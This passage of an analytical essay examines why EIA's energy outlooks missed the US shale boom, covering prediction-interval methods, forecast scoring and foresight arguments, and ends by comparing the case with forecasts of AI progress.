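Shale alone can't explain such low coverage. Even if no actual values had fallen inside the envelope for crude output, gas output, gas consumption or either measure of the gas price, an overall average of 13.7% would mean that the other 13 quantities averaged only 19%. If the four coal quantities also had zero coverage, because cheap gas displaced coal, the remaining nine would have averaged 27%.

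The 1,100 comparisons provide less evidence than 1,100 independent ones would, because the actual values come from only twelve years, 2004 to 2015, and the recession that began in 2008 pushed many kinds of energy use below EIA's projections at the same time. Coverage might have been better in a calmer decade, but probably still far below 68%.

Kaack and colleagues also noticed that the width of the envelope changed greatly between editions and was somewhat correlated with the number of cases EIA published. A planner comparing two editions could therefore have taken a wider envelope as a sign of greater uncertainty when it partly reflected a larger number of cases.

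### "No change" as a rival forecast

Kaack and colleagues compared the reference case with persistence, a forecast that assumes a quantity will stay at its latest value. Persistence was more accurate for 10 of the 18 quantities. The researchers thought this was probably peculiar to the decade, because several long trends had stopped. Electricity sales, for example, had grown for years and then went flat. A straight line through the previous seven years of data also beat the reference case significantly for eight quantities, but the researchers had chosen seven years because it worked best over the test period, which gave the line an unfair advantage.

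A persistence forecast, which assumes no change, would not have helped anyone foresee the shale boom. Applied to AEO2006, it gives 18.1 Tcf of gas and 5.3 mb/d of crude in 2015, both further from the actual values than EIA's projections. It would have done better than AEO2010, in which EIA projected falling gas output.

The researchers also tried correcting each new projection by the median of EIA's past errors. This made the projection worse for 16 of the 18 quantities, all except coal output and home energy use, because EIA's errors had often changed direction. Past errors were a poor guide to whether the next projection would be too high or too low, but they could still show how large its error might be.

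### Error bars from past errors

An empirical prediction interval is a range that an analyst builds around a forecast using the same forecaster's past errors. The statisticians Williams and Goodman published the method in 1971, and the US National Hurricane Center uses a version of it to draw the cone around a storm's expected track. The method doesn't require a theory of why the forecasts went wrong, but it assumes that future errors will resemble past ones.

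For most quantities, Kaack and colleagues defined the error as

ε = ŷ / y − 1

where ŷ is the projected value and y the actual one. An error of −0.2 means that the projection was 20% too low. They grouped the errors by horizon, because projections ten years ahead miss by more than projections two years ahead. In their simplest version, the analyst calculates the standard deviation of the errors at each horizon and draws a normal distribution with that spread around the new reference case. To turn an error back into a possible outcome, one solves the equation for y, which gives y = ŷ / (1 + ε). For prices they used the logarithm of ŷ / y, since a price projection can be several hundred percent too high but never more than 100% too low.

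They tested this version against three others.

| Method | Shape of the distribution | Where the spread comes from | Centred on the reference case? | Quantities for which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, from errors | Normal | Past projection errors | Yes | 9 |
| Shifted past errors | Same as the past errors | Past projection errors | Yes | 4 |
| Normal, from history | Normal | How much the quantity itself changed over the same number of years | Yes | 3 |
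| Unshifted past errors | Same as the past errors | Past projection errors | No | 2 |

The researchers used data from 1985 to 2002 to train the methods and later data to test them.

### Scoring a range

Coverage can't rank these methods by itself, because it rewards wide ranges. Kaack and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score, which also penalizes unnecessary width. For a single outcome it is

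CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(z ≥ x)]² dz

Here x is the actual value and F(z) is the probability that the forecast gave to a value of z or less. The term 1(z ≥ x) is 0 when z is below x and 1 otherwise, so it describes a forecast that gave the actual value with certainty. The score adds up the squared gap between the two curves, and lower is better. It also equals the average distance between the outcome and values drawn at random from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such values. If the forecast is a single number, the score is the size of the error.

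Suppose a reference case projects gas output of 20 Tcf, with a low case of 19 and a high case of 22. The table shows how three forecasts score under two possible outcomes.

| Forecast | Score if output is 21 Tcf | Score if output is 27 Tcf |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case only: 20 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Three equally likely cases: 19, 20 and 22 | 0.7 | 6.0 |
| Normal distribution around 20, standard deviation 3 | 0.8 | 5.3 |

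The narrow set of cases scores best when output is close to the reference case, and the wide distribution scores best when output is far from it. A method therefore gets a good average score only if the width of its range matches the size of the errors that occur.

Kaack and colleagues scored EIA's cases as in the middle row, giving equal weight to the reference case and the two ends of the envelope. In their two main examples, the gas price and electricity sales, this scored only slightly better than the reference case alone. The normal distribution based on past errors scored significantly better than EIA's cases for all 18 quantities. It ranked first of the four methods for both gas and crude output, and first or second for 14 of the 18 quantities.

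They also tried a more generous reading of EIA's cases, treating them as a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the distance from the reference case to the farthest case. Under that reading, EIA expects about a third of outcomes to fall farther from the reference case than its most extreme case does. The best empirical method still performed significantly better for every quantity except petroleum consumption, where their confidence was only 74%.

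The differences among the empirical methods were often tiny. For gas consumption, the best method beat the second best by 0.2%, and the order changed when the researchers removed the 2015 data. The evidence for using some record of past errors is therefore much stronger than the evidence for using a normal distribution. The researchers also treated each comparison as independent in their significance tests, but successive editions often miss the same outcome for the same reason, so the true confidence is probably lower than the stated 95%.

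### The shale errors in standard deviations

In AEO2006, EIA projected that the US would produce 20.36 Tcf of gas and 5.84 mb/d of crude in 2015. Actual output was about 27.1 Tcf of gas and 9.4 mb/d of crude. Kaack and colleagues published standard deviations for each horizon. They count horizons from the year before release, so 2015 is ten years ahead in AEO2006.

| AEO2006 projection for 2015 | Gas output | Crude output |
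|---|---|---|
| Projected ÷ actual − 1 | −0.25 | −0.38 |
| Ten-year standard deviation | 0.129 | 0.144 |
| Error in standard deviations | −1.9 | −2.6 |
| 95% range around the projection | 16.2 to 27.3 Tcf | 4.6 to 8.1 mb/d |
| Actual output | 27.1 Tcf | 9.4 mb/d |

By this measure, the gas error was large but not extraordinary. Under a normal distribution, an error at least that large in either direction would occur about once in 18 tries, compared with about once in 120 for the crude error.

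However, nobody could have drawn these ranges in 2006. Kaack and colleagues used editions up to AEO2016, so their standard deviations already include the shale errors. The AEO2006 miss is one of the 23 errors used to calculate each ten-year figure.

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook (AEO) Retrospective Review* (2020) lists the errors in the crude output projections of every edition since AEO1994, the first produced with NEMS, so one can work out what was known at the time. The table shows each edition's ten-year error, with years counted the same way. The last column gives the root mean square, the square root of the average squared error.

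| Editions | Years projected | Ten-year errors in crude output, % | Typical size, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEO1994 to AEO1996 | 2003 to 2005 | −12.7, −4.9, +1.3 | 8 |
| AEO1997 to AEO2002 | 2006 to 2011 | +7.5, +12.6, +13.3, −3.1, −6.0, −10.5 | 10 |
| AEO2003 to AEO2006 | 2012 to 2015 | −16.1, −24.1, −35.7, −38.0 | 30 |
| AEO2007 to AEO2010 | 2016 to 2019 | −33.1, −33.0, −49.3, −50.5 | 42 |

An analyst in 2006 who used only NEMS editions had three errors in ten-year projections to work from, typically 8% in size. By that measure, the 38% miss in AEO2006 is nearly five standard deviations, and a 95% range for 2015 would have run from 5.1 to 6.9 mb/d. Three errors are too few to estimate a spread well, and the t-distribution, the usual correction for such a small sample, raises the upper end to 7.8 mb/d. Older editions would have given the analyst more errors, but EIA made those editions with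 different models.

The highest crude output in any AEO2006 case, for any year, was 6.2 mb/d, so EIA's range was narrower than even its errors known at the time justified. Actual output of 9.4 mb/d would still have been far outside a range based on those errors, because the largest ten-year error in the nine editions before AEO2003 was 13.3%, about a third of the error in AEO2006.

The later errors widened the error bars, and by 2020 EIA's own ten-year standard deviation was 0.206 for both crude and gas output. By that measure, the AEO2006 misses shrink to 1.8 standard deviations for crude and 1.2 for gas. Even 0.206 is too small for a distribution centred on the reference case. A standard deviation measures distance from the average error, and the average for crude had fallen to −17%. Measured from zero, the typical error in the 17 editions was 26%.

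A weakness of this method is that a ten-year error can't be measured until ten years after the projection. An analyst using ten-year errors in 2012 had only just seen the first large miss, in AEO2003. Shorter horizons give an earlier warning. After four years, AEO2010's crude projection for 2013 was already 24% too low.

### Earlier warnings about narrow ranges

In 1992, before EIA first used NEMS for an outlook, the National Research Council recommended that the agency run it with several probabilistic techniques, including Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs. According to Kaack and colleagues, the Council saw that the full model would be too slow for this and asked for simplified versions of its modules. They add that such methods are difficult to use and may not be feasible for a model like NEMS.

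*Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) analysed the errors in past forecasts for more than 170 energy-producing and energy-consuming sectors of the US economy. Outcomes far from the forecast were more common than a normal distribution predicts. Triangular distributions, which some analysts used instead, did even worse because they give no probability to anything beyond their end points. An envelope has the same fault if a planner treats its edges as limits. A related paper, *Statistics of past errors as source of safety factors for current models*, recommends an exponential distribution, whose probabilities fall off more slowly than a normal distribution's, to allow for uncertainty that researchers do not suspect.

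The choice of distribution matters most for the largest errors. The AEO2006 crude error was 4.8 standard deviations, based on the three errors known in 2006. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a miss at least that large is less than one in 600,000. With the same standard deviation but exponential tails on both sides, it is about one in 900. An analyst who took the normal distribution literally would therefore have ruled out an error that was unlikely but possible under the other distribution. Neither estimate is very reliable, because both rest on only three past errors.

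Kaack and colleagues knew of this problem but still preferred the normal distribution for most quantities. One reason is that a plain list of past errors has even shorter tails, since it can't include an error bigger than any so far. In 2006 such a list, taken from the three NEMS editions, would have capped the range for 2015 crude output at 6.7 mb/d.

Morgan, who co-wrote the 2017 study, had also written a paper about scenarios with David Keith in 2008. Kaack and colleagues cite that paper for the point that readers easily misinterpret scenarios, and as one of several that criticized energy outlooks for not giving probabilities.

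EIA had published a yearly evaluation of its own projection errors since 1996. *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation* (Sanchez, 2003) reported that projections had generally been least accurate for natural gas, and that the average error in the wellhead price was 57%. Yet the supply and price cases in AEO2006 put the 2030 gas price between 16% below and 30% above the reference case.

The comparison is a little unfair because the 57% average goes back to 1982 and includes early editions in which EIA greatly overestimated prices. The average had been 72% five years earlier. Sanchez also noted that EIA had assumed too little technological progress in gas production in its early outlooks but too much in recent ones. Staff who had just read that evaluation might well have thought they were more likely to overestimate progress than to underestimate it.

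### EIA's defence and the reply

EIA can answer that its side cases carry no probabilities, so nobody should expect them to cover any particular share of outcomes. Kaack and colleagues accept this, writing that a range meant to express uncertainty would require EIA to change several assumptions at once and to say how likely each combination was. EIA can defend its reference case in a similar way. It wrote in an early edition of its *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation* that assuming no change in laws "virtually guarantees that the forecasts will be in error".

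They reply that EIA also presents the cases as its treatment of uncertainty, and they quote a statement from AEO2017 that EIA "addresses the uncertainty inherent in energy projections by developing side cases". EIA still uses similar language. In AEO2026, it says that its cases "represent a range of outcomes", though in a separate description it says more modestly that they illustrate "some of these uncertainties".

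The defence does show that EIA never promised high coverage. But if the outlook offers only the side cases, many readers will use them to judge how wrong the projection might be, whatever EIA intended. Kaack and colleagues wanted EIA to keep the cases, which help readers see how the assumptions affect the results, and to publish error bars as well. They recommended that it add standard deviations to its regular reviews of past projections.

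After hosting a presentation of the study, EIA included a table of standard deviations for horizons of up to 15 years in its 2020 review and noted that the method comes from Kaack and colleagues. Readers of the outlook still had to find the table in that separate document and calculate the ranges themselves. For example, for AEO2021's projection of gas output in 2030, ten years ahead, the 2020 figures give a 95% range from about 29% below the reference case to 68% above it. The range is lopsided because the method divides the projection by one plus the error.

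The errors kept growing after that review. EIA's *Comparison of AEO Reference case projections with realized outcomes, 1994-2021* puts the average error, over all editions and horizons, at 19.4% for crude output and 11.3% for dry gas output, up from 17.6% and 10.1% two years earlier. The average errors were larger for coal consumption (36%), which cheap gas reduced, and for solar power (46%), where shale was not the cause.

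### A later test on short-term forecasts

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Agovic (2026) applied the same four methods to EIA's monthly *Short-Term Energy Outlook* from 2004 to 2024. The thesis supervisor was David Daniels, whom Kaack and colleagues had thanked for taking part in their discussion with EIA.

Agovic found that forecasts of physical quantities such as crude output were fairly accurate up to two years ahead, while forecasts of fuel and electricity prices had much larger errors. The ranking of methods also changed, with distributions that kept the shape of past errors generally scoring better than normal ones. This was especially true for volatile prices, because the normal distribution underestimated the chance of extreme spikes. Monthly forecasts provide far more errors than yearly outlooks,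 which may be why the exact shape of the errors was more useful here. The thesis does not test EIA's side cases, so it neither confirms nor weakens the 13.7% figure.

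## Could the boom have been foreseen?

Analysts disagree about whether forecasters could have foreseen the boom. Some call it a black swan, an event so unlike the past that no model could have included it. Others say that forecasters knew shale gas was possible but could not predict its size or timing, because small differences in cost had very large effects. Energy researchers have called this kind of surprise a "dying swan". Jorge Leis and Mark Gottfredson of the consulting firm Bain & Company are the least forgiving. In JPT's *Beyond Forecasting* (2014), they write that "there were indicators pointing to a shale gas supply shock" and that most executives had no systematic way to look for them.

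### The black swan

The writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularized the term for events that are rare, have extreme effects and look predictable only afterwards. In symbols, the forecaster's problem is

y = f(X) + ε + z

where y is the quantity to forecast, f(X) the model's estimate from what the forecaster knows, ε the ordinary error whose size the forecaster can estimate, and z the effect of everything the model leaves out. If z is usually close to zero, a model can work well for decades and then fail badly, and its past errors give no warning.

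The best argument for this view is that so many well-informed people with money at stake missed the boom. Hart Energy reports that one private equity firm turned down companies looking for Barnett gas in the early 2000s because the field seemed to need a gas price of at least $6. According to Oil and Gas Investor, the veteran forecaster Henry Groppe told 450 oil and gas executives around 2010, when the boom was well under way, that gas prices would double within 12 to 18 months, but they fell.

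The equation fits oil better than gas. EIA's model in AEO2006 had no category for tight oil, so tight oil was part of z. The model did include shale gas, with the right variables, but EIA gave them values that were far too low. EIA had already written in its 1993 outlook that very large quantities of gas might exist in rock of very low permeability, though neither the volumes nor the costs were "understood with any precision". A reader could have concluded from this that a boom was possible, but not how big it would be or when it would come.

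### The dying swan

Suppose someone has to forecast whether a sick swan will be alive tomorrow. "Alive" has been the right answer every day so far, so the swan's death would break a perfect record, but it would hardly astonish anyone who knew the bird was ill. A formula that behaves this way is

y = ((X + ε) / h)ⁿ

where h is a threshold and n a large number. Take n = 100, purely for illustration. If X + ε is 3% below the threshold, y is 0.05. If it is 3% above, y is 19, or about 400 times as much. Far from the threshold, it is easy to say whether y will be large or small. Close to it, a tiny error in X changes the answer completely.

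For shale, X could be the price of gas and h the break-even price of a well. In the worked example of a Barnett well, the gas price in the late 1990s was 0.8 to 0.97 times the break-even price with gel fracturing and 1.3 to 1.6 times with slickwater. A forecaster in 1997 could reasonably have been unsure whether shale would ever be profitable.

By the mid-2000s, however, the ratio for a good vertical well in the Barnett was above four, far from marginal. The threshold argument is a better excuse for the projections of the 1990s than for AEO2006. Defenders of AEO2006 could answer that the thresholds that mattered in 2005 were those of the other shales, where hardly anyone had drilled a modern well. That is a fair reply, since most of the later growth came from those fields.

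The part of the argument about compounding is stronger. Pollastro's *Mississippian Barnett Shale, Fort Worth Basin, Texas* put US shale gas output at about 0.6 Tcf a year, of which the Barnett supplied more than 0.35 Tcf in 2004. The table starts from 0.6 Tcf in 2004 and applies four growth rates. The Barnett's rate uses a 1998 figure from Navigant Consulting's *North American Natural Gas Supply Assessment* (2008), and the actual output comes from EIA's *U.S. Shale Production* (2022).

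| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Shale gas output in 2015, Tcf |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Official projection of at least 1 Tcf in 2015, cited by Pollastro | 1.0 |
| 17% | Average for all US shale gas, 2000 to 2006 | 3.4 |
| 34% | Actual growth, 2004 to 2015 | 15.2 |
| 47% | Average for the Barnett, 1998 to 2004 | 42 |

The last figure is more than total US gas output in 2026. An analyst in 2005 could have defended 17% or 47%, but had no particular reason to choose 34%. The official 5% is much harder to defend, because shale output had been growing about three times as fast.

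### What a careful reader could have known

The argument that forecasters should have foreseen the boom rests on public evidence, some of it old. In 1997 the energy economist Hans-Holger Rogner estimated that the world's shales held 16,112 Tcf of gas, including about 3,800 Tcf in North America, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Shale gas resource estimates*. These figures covered all the gas in the ground, most of which companies could not extract, but a tenth of the North American gas would have supplied the United States for about 17 years. A survey that EIA commissioned in 2011 put the US figure at 3,284 Tcf, so Rogner's estimate was roughly right.

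Rogner's estimate did not help predict when the boom would come. He assumed that technical progress would lower costs by 1% a year, so that fuel costing $40 per barrel of oil equivalent would cost $24 after fifty years. Slickwater achieved about the same 40% drop in the Barnett within a few years. He also estimated that there was about 45 times as much gas in methane hydrates as in shale. Hydrates are an ice-like mixture of gas and water found under the seabed and in frozen ground. A reader who chose the next big source of gas by its size would have chosen hydrates, which no company yet produces commercially.

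*Fractured shale-gas systems* (Curtis, 2002) reviewed the American shales in more detail and estimated that they held 497 to 783 Tcf of gas, of which companies could recover 31 to 76 Tcf. The Ohio Shale, in Appalachia, had the largest share. In 2011 EIA put the recoverable amount at 862 Tcf, and by the end of 2016 companies had already produced more than Curtis's upper estimate of recoverable gas. Curtis's readers could have noticed that companies were expected to recover only 6 to 10% of the gas, so better fracturing could multiply the supply even if no one found another field. But they would also have looked for it in the wrong place, since little of the gas produced by 2016 came from the Ohio Shale.

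Devon Energy's $3.5 billion purchase of Mitchell in January 2002 was a different kind of evidence, because Devon was risking its own money. If the whole price had been for gas in the ground, at $1 per thousand cubic feet, it would have paid for 3.5 Tcf, or about two months of US consumption. According to Hart Energy, three financial firms committed $260 million to a new Barnett producer, Antero Resources, in 2003 and sold it about two years later for $900 million. These deals showed that the Barnett was profitable, but not that shale would transform the national supply.

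Barnett output was the most useful evidence. Bowker counted 12 companies operating 566 wells there in January 2000, and 44 operating well over 2,000 in 2003. By 2005 the news had spread far beyond geologists. Texas *Senate Resolution No. 635* called the Barnett "the hottest gas play in the country" and put its remaining gas at 30 Tcf. Hart Energy (2005) told the industry that shales were "the most attractive plays around".

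A field with 30 Tcf could produce 1.5 to 2 Tcf a year for 15 to 20 years, or roughly a tenth of US output. The Barnett produced 1.9 Tcf in 2010, so a careful reader could have estimated the size of this one field about right. The US Geological Survey's estimate was slightly lower, at 26 Tcf. Oil & Gas Journal's *Seven plays dominate North America activity* pointed out that by the end of 2008, companies had already produced 5 Tcf and booked another 20 Tcf as proved reserves.

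In 2005, it was hard to know whether other shales would do as well as the Barnett. Bowker thought the Barnett might serve as a model for finding more productive shales, but warned that "every shale reservoir is unique" and that companies would fail at first if they copied methods from one to another. In 1998, Kuuskraa and colleagues had also acknowledged that their method of estimating the Barnett's gas assumed existing technology would continue, even though technology mattered more than almost anything else. They asked how an assessment could do better.

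### The nearest predictions

Nobody seems to have published a projection of shale gas before 2007 that came close to what happened. The nearest is probably a case in *Outlook bright for U.S. natural gas resources* (Kuuskraa, 1998), where rapid technical progress raises output of all unconventional gas from 4 Tcf in 1997 to nearly 12 Tcf in 2020. With slow progress, output falls below 3 Tcf. Kuuskraa worked at Advanced Resources International, which had just built the unconventional gas model for EIA. He argued, correctly, that technology was the most important influence on future supply that anyone could control, and his range was much wider than the one in AEO2006. But shale alone produced 26 Tcf in 2020, more than twice his high case for shale, tight sandstone and coal seams together.

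Some projections of total gas output came closer. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2002 with Projections to 2020* has output reaching 28.5 Tcf in 2020, about 15% below the actual figure, and the previous edition was slightly closer. EIA expected demand to grow quickly and supply to keep up through ordinary technical progress. It is hard to give EIA much credit for the gas output figure, because it also projected half the actual crude output for 2020 and net gas imports of 5.5 Tcf, when the country was a net exporter.

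Optimists in the 1990s had also expected abundant gas too early. Kuuskraa cites projections from EIA, the Gas Research Institute and the energy company Enron that US gas consumption would reach at least 30 Tcf by 2010, with prices staying around $2.00 to $2.50. Consumption in 2010 was about 24 Tcf. When prices rose in 2000, forecasters had good reason to distrust those who had promised cheap and plentiful gas, even though they were eventually proved right about abundance.

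In 2008 Navigant Consulting came much closer. Its analysts fitted a curve to shale output and found that, if growth kept accelerating, the main fields would produce 27 Bcf/d by 2015. They labeled this projection "Too Much for the Market" and chose a straight-line one instead, which reached the same level around 2025. US shale output passed 27 Bcf/d in 2012 and averaged 42 Bcf/d in 2015, though that total includes some fields Navigant left out. The market absorbed the gas because its price fell and power companies burned more of it.

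Readers had reason to be suspicious of Navigant's study. Oil & Gas Journal's *A gas study's unintended impact* (2008) noted that the client was a foundation chaired by Aubrey McClendon, the head of the shale gas producer Chesapeake Energy. The blog Resource Insights (2008) remarked that only a lousy consultant fails to reach the conclusion a client wants. It also listed the projected straight-line growth among the study's weaknesses, but that projection turned out to be too low.

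Resource estimates were rising fast by then. A chart in *Natural Gas Market Overview* (2008), from the interstate pipeline regulator FERC, uses the foundation's data to put recoverable gas in the Marcellus at 34 Tcf in 2006 and 262 Tcf in 2008. Oil & Gas Journal's *Shale plays push up US gas resource estimate* reports that the Potential Gas Committee, a more cautious group guided by Curtis's agency at the Colorado School of Mines, raised its estimate of all US gas from 1,321 to 1,836 Tcf over the same two years.

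On this record, a good forecaster in 2005 should have expected the Barnett to become a major field and treated a much larger boom as a real possibility, but nobody had enough evidence to make that boom the central projection. That had changed by the end of 2008, because four more shales had begun to produce and an ordinary extrapolation gave a projection that was, if anything, too low.

### Was the boom discontinuous?

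Whether the boom looks foreseeable depends on which production series is used. The Barnett's output grew by an average of 47% a year from 1998 to 2004, and at almost exactly the same rate from 2004 to 2007. Growth in national shale output rose from 17% a year before 2006 to 48% a year afterwards, but much of that acceleration came from the changing mix of fields. In 2000 most shale gas came from old fields in Michigan and Appalachia that were barely growing, and they held down the average growth rate until the Barnett's output overtook theirs.

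| Bcf/d | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shale gas output | about 2 | 15 | 42 | 71 |
| All gas output | 50 | 59 | 74 | 92 |
| Net gas imports | 10 | 7 | 3 | −7 |

Total gas output hid the early growth in the same way. Another year of 47% growth in the Barnett after 2004 added less than 1% to national output, an increase that a hurricane could easily cancel. In 2010 alone, shale added 2.2 Tcf, more than a tenth of national output. Someone who looked only at the total would have seen years of stagnation and then a sharp rise, even though shale output had been growing all along.

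Trade figures look even more dramatic because they changed sign. The United States became a net gas exporter in April 2017, but by then imports had been shrinking for about ten years. Percentage errors exaggerate this kind of change because they are divided by the actual value, which passes through zero. In EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), the standard deviation of ten-year errors is 21% for gas output and 827% for net gas imports.

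US crude oil production comes closest to a real break from past trends, because it had been falling for more than twenty years and then more than doubled between 2008 and 2018. During the boom, net imports fell from a peak of 60% of US liquid fuel to below 16%, according to Fuels Market News. But tight oil production had already been growing in Montana since 2000.

A forecaster who watched the Barnett Shale would have had several years of warning, but would have needed to know in advance that it was the field to watch.

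### Remedies and false alarms

Leis and Gottfredson recommend that companies write several scenarios, decide which events would show that one is coming true, and track early signs of those events. In 2005 the obvious signs to track for shale were the Barnett's growing output, the number of companies drilling there and the success of horizontal wells, and all of them pointed to a boom.

The same signs would also have pointed to booms that stayed small. Kuuskraa reports that output of unconventional gas doubled between 1990 and 1997, mainly because of gas from coal seams and the Antrim Shale in Michigan. Coal seam gas grew from small projects in the 1980s to 1 Tcf a year by 1996, but later peaked at about 2 Tcf. The Antrim never became important nationally and was in decline by 2010. Anyone watching for small sources that grow quickly would have flagged at least three between 1990 and 2005,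 and only the Barnett led to a transformation of US supply. Leis and Gottfredson do not say what rule would have told the three apart.

Their own 2014 scenarios for 2030 ranged from 8 to 14 mb/d for US oil output and from under 50 to over 120 Bcf/d for gas. Estimated output in 2026, 13.9 mb/d and 113 Bcf/d, is near the top of both ranges. But the gas range was about as wide as the country's entire gas output at the time, and their lowest gas price, $4 in 2012 dollars, was well above the price in 2026.

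In AEO2006, EIA left the row for new shale recovery methods blank. An explicit breakthrough case would have filled it, but the numbers would have been hard to choose. If EIA had assumed that four more shales would each produce as much in 2015 as the Barnett had in 2004, that would have added 1.4 Tcf, enough to replace about a third of the LNG imports that AEO2006 projected for 2025. This would have been a useful warning to anyone planning an import terminal, but actual shale output in 2015 was more than forty times the Barnett's 2004 level. A modeler would have had a hard time justifying such a high figure in an official outlook in 2005.

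EIA would also have had to decide which breakthroughs to include. Kuuskraa's 1998 list of poorly understood resources that might "step to the forefront" consisted of deep gas, shale gas, gas beneath old lava flows and hydrates. If EIA had included a breakthrough case for each, only the shale gas case would have come true.

Forecasters can widen their error bars without choosing which technology to bet on. But the range for crude based on the few projection errors known in 2005 was still too narrow. Error bars that reflected those errors would have given planners reason to be less confident, but no indication of whether to prepare for scarcity or abundance.

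The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how people respond to them. If one alarm in four is real, acting on all four pays only when missing the real one costs more than three times as much as responding to a false one. *Shale Gas Is Not A Revolution* (2024) puts the original cost of the US import terminals at about $18 billion and their average use at 7% of capacity. Building export terminals in 2005 on the evidence of the Barnett would have been reckless. Costello and colleagues' advice against hasty commitments implied a more modest response, such as waiting two years before starting another import terminal. That would have cost the terminal's owner two years of revenue if gas was scarce, and could have saved the whole investment if it was not.

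## What the case can and cannot teach about forecasting AI

Almost nobody seems to have used the shale boom as a precedent for forecasting artificial intelligence (AI). The closest published comparison, Axios' *The 2010s oil bust could tell us AI's future* (2025), is about investment. Shale companies spent heavily on growth and suffered when oil prices collapsed in late 2014, and some people think AI companies could suffer in the same way. That comparison is about who profits from a technology once it works, whereas EIA had to judge in 2005 how well the technology would work.

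Some writers on energy have discussed why forecasts miss major changes, though they weren't addressing AI forecasting. Dessler, a climate scientist, groups fracking with cheap solar power as two advances that most forecasts missed, because it is hard to predict how fast a technology will improve. A 2002 review of US energy forecasts, described by Berkeley Lab, concluded that forecasters between 1950 and 1980 "underestimated the importance of unmodeled surprises". Those forecasters mostly overestimated how much energy Americans would use by 2000, whereas the forecasts that missed the shale boom underestimated production. An article in JPT uses AI's early turn towards rule-based methods to explain what went wrong in climate policy.

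### Old techniques and historical rates

Companies made shale gas cheap by combining methods that engineers already knew. Something similar happened in AI in 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI combined large language models with reinforcement learning, a way of training by reward that researchers had studied for decades. Since then, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's combined scale for many tests, has risen about twice as fast as before.

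The blogger nostalgebraist breaks the index down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a discussion thread that is still running. OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024. Anthropic's kept improving at their old pace until late 2025, when that pace also roughly doubled. The industry's best score came from whichever company was ahead, much as growth in national shale output came first from the Barnett and later from other fields. Someone who tracked only the best score would not have noticed that Anthropic's speed-up was still to come.

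AI forecasters, like EIA, have had to estimate rates of progress from little historical data. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of when AI might transform the economy required an estimate of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. According to Astral Codex Ten, only one study had tried to measure this. Small errors in such a rate compound quickly. For example, if the computation needed halved every two years instead of every three, it would fall to 1/64 of its original level after 12 years instead of 1/16, and after 24 years the two projections would differ by a factor of 16.

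In an older example from Epoch AI, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts in 2012 how far their field had moved towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years. Extrapolating from their answers put human-level AI a century or more away. The method was sensible, but nearly all of the data came from before modern neural networks dominated the field. An analyst who used Appalachian wells to project shale gas production would have had the same problem.

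### Forecasts and outcomes since 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of the 38 were about AI: one on winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and three on results on the tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

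In 2025 the institute started a regular survey of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results. Some of the survey's questions concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Metaculus, a forecasting site where anyone can make predictions, has a question about the same prizes (isinlor, 2020).

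| Question | Asked in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY | 2022 | Chance given to the actual result: experts 21%, 25% and 44%; superforecasters 9%, 7% and 20% | Scores well above expectations |
| AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | 2022 | Experts $3.50 per kg, superforecasters $4.50 | $7.50 |
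| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 2022 | Experts 600,000 tonnes, superforecasters 320,000 | 10,000 tonnes |
| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium problem by 2030 | 2025 | Experts 20.4%, superforecasters 20.5% | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |
| Date of the next Millennium solution | Late 2025 | September 2031, middle half of the range October 2028 to February 2036 | November 2026 |
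| Best score on very hard coding problems | Late 2025 | Experts 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Spring 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |

One in five events forecast at 20% should happen, so one such event doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. But on every AI question in the table, progress came sooner than forecast. If the four AI questions from 2022 had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 for all four outcomes, and the experts' figures about one in 500. But faster progress in language models drove all four, so they are closer to one large error than to four separate ones, like EIA's errors in successive years of the shale boom.

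The coding result is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took only weeks to reach the score that the median expert expected at the end of 2030. But the test set had only 15 problems, so that score of 33% means five correct answers, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The task-length forecast was probably further off than the table suggests, because more than seven months of 2026 remained and the record can only rise. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a starting figure of 1.5 hours on April 20, and one new Anthropic model doubled it before the survey closed.

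Across all 38 questions in the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, "no change" and "continue the trend". Kaack and colleagues had found that "no change" also did surprisingly well against EIA's projections. These results don't make "no change" a good rule for AI, since it would have missed every advance in the table. "Continue the trend" is more useful if the forecaster picks the right trend and that trend continues.

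### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open for 167 years when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof on November 20, 2026. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude, and that the 17 million lines of code he released in the proof-checking language Lean passed several independent checks.

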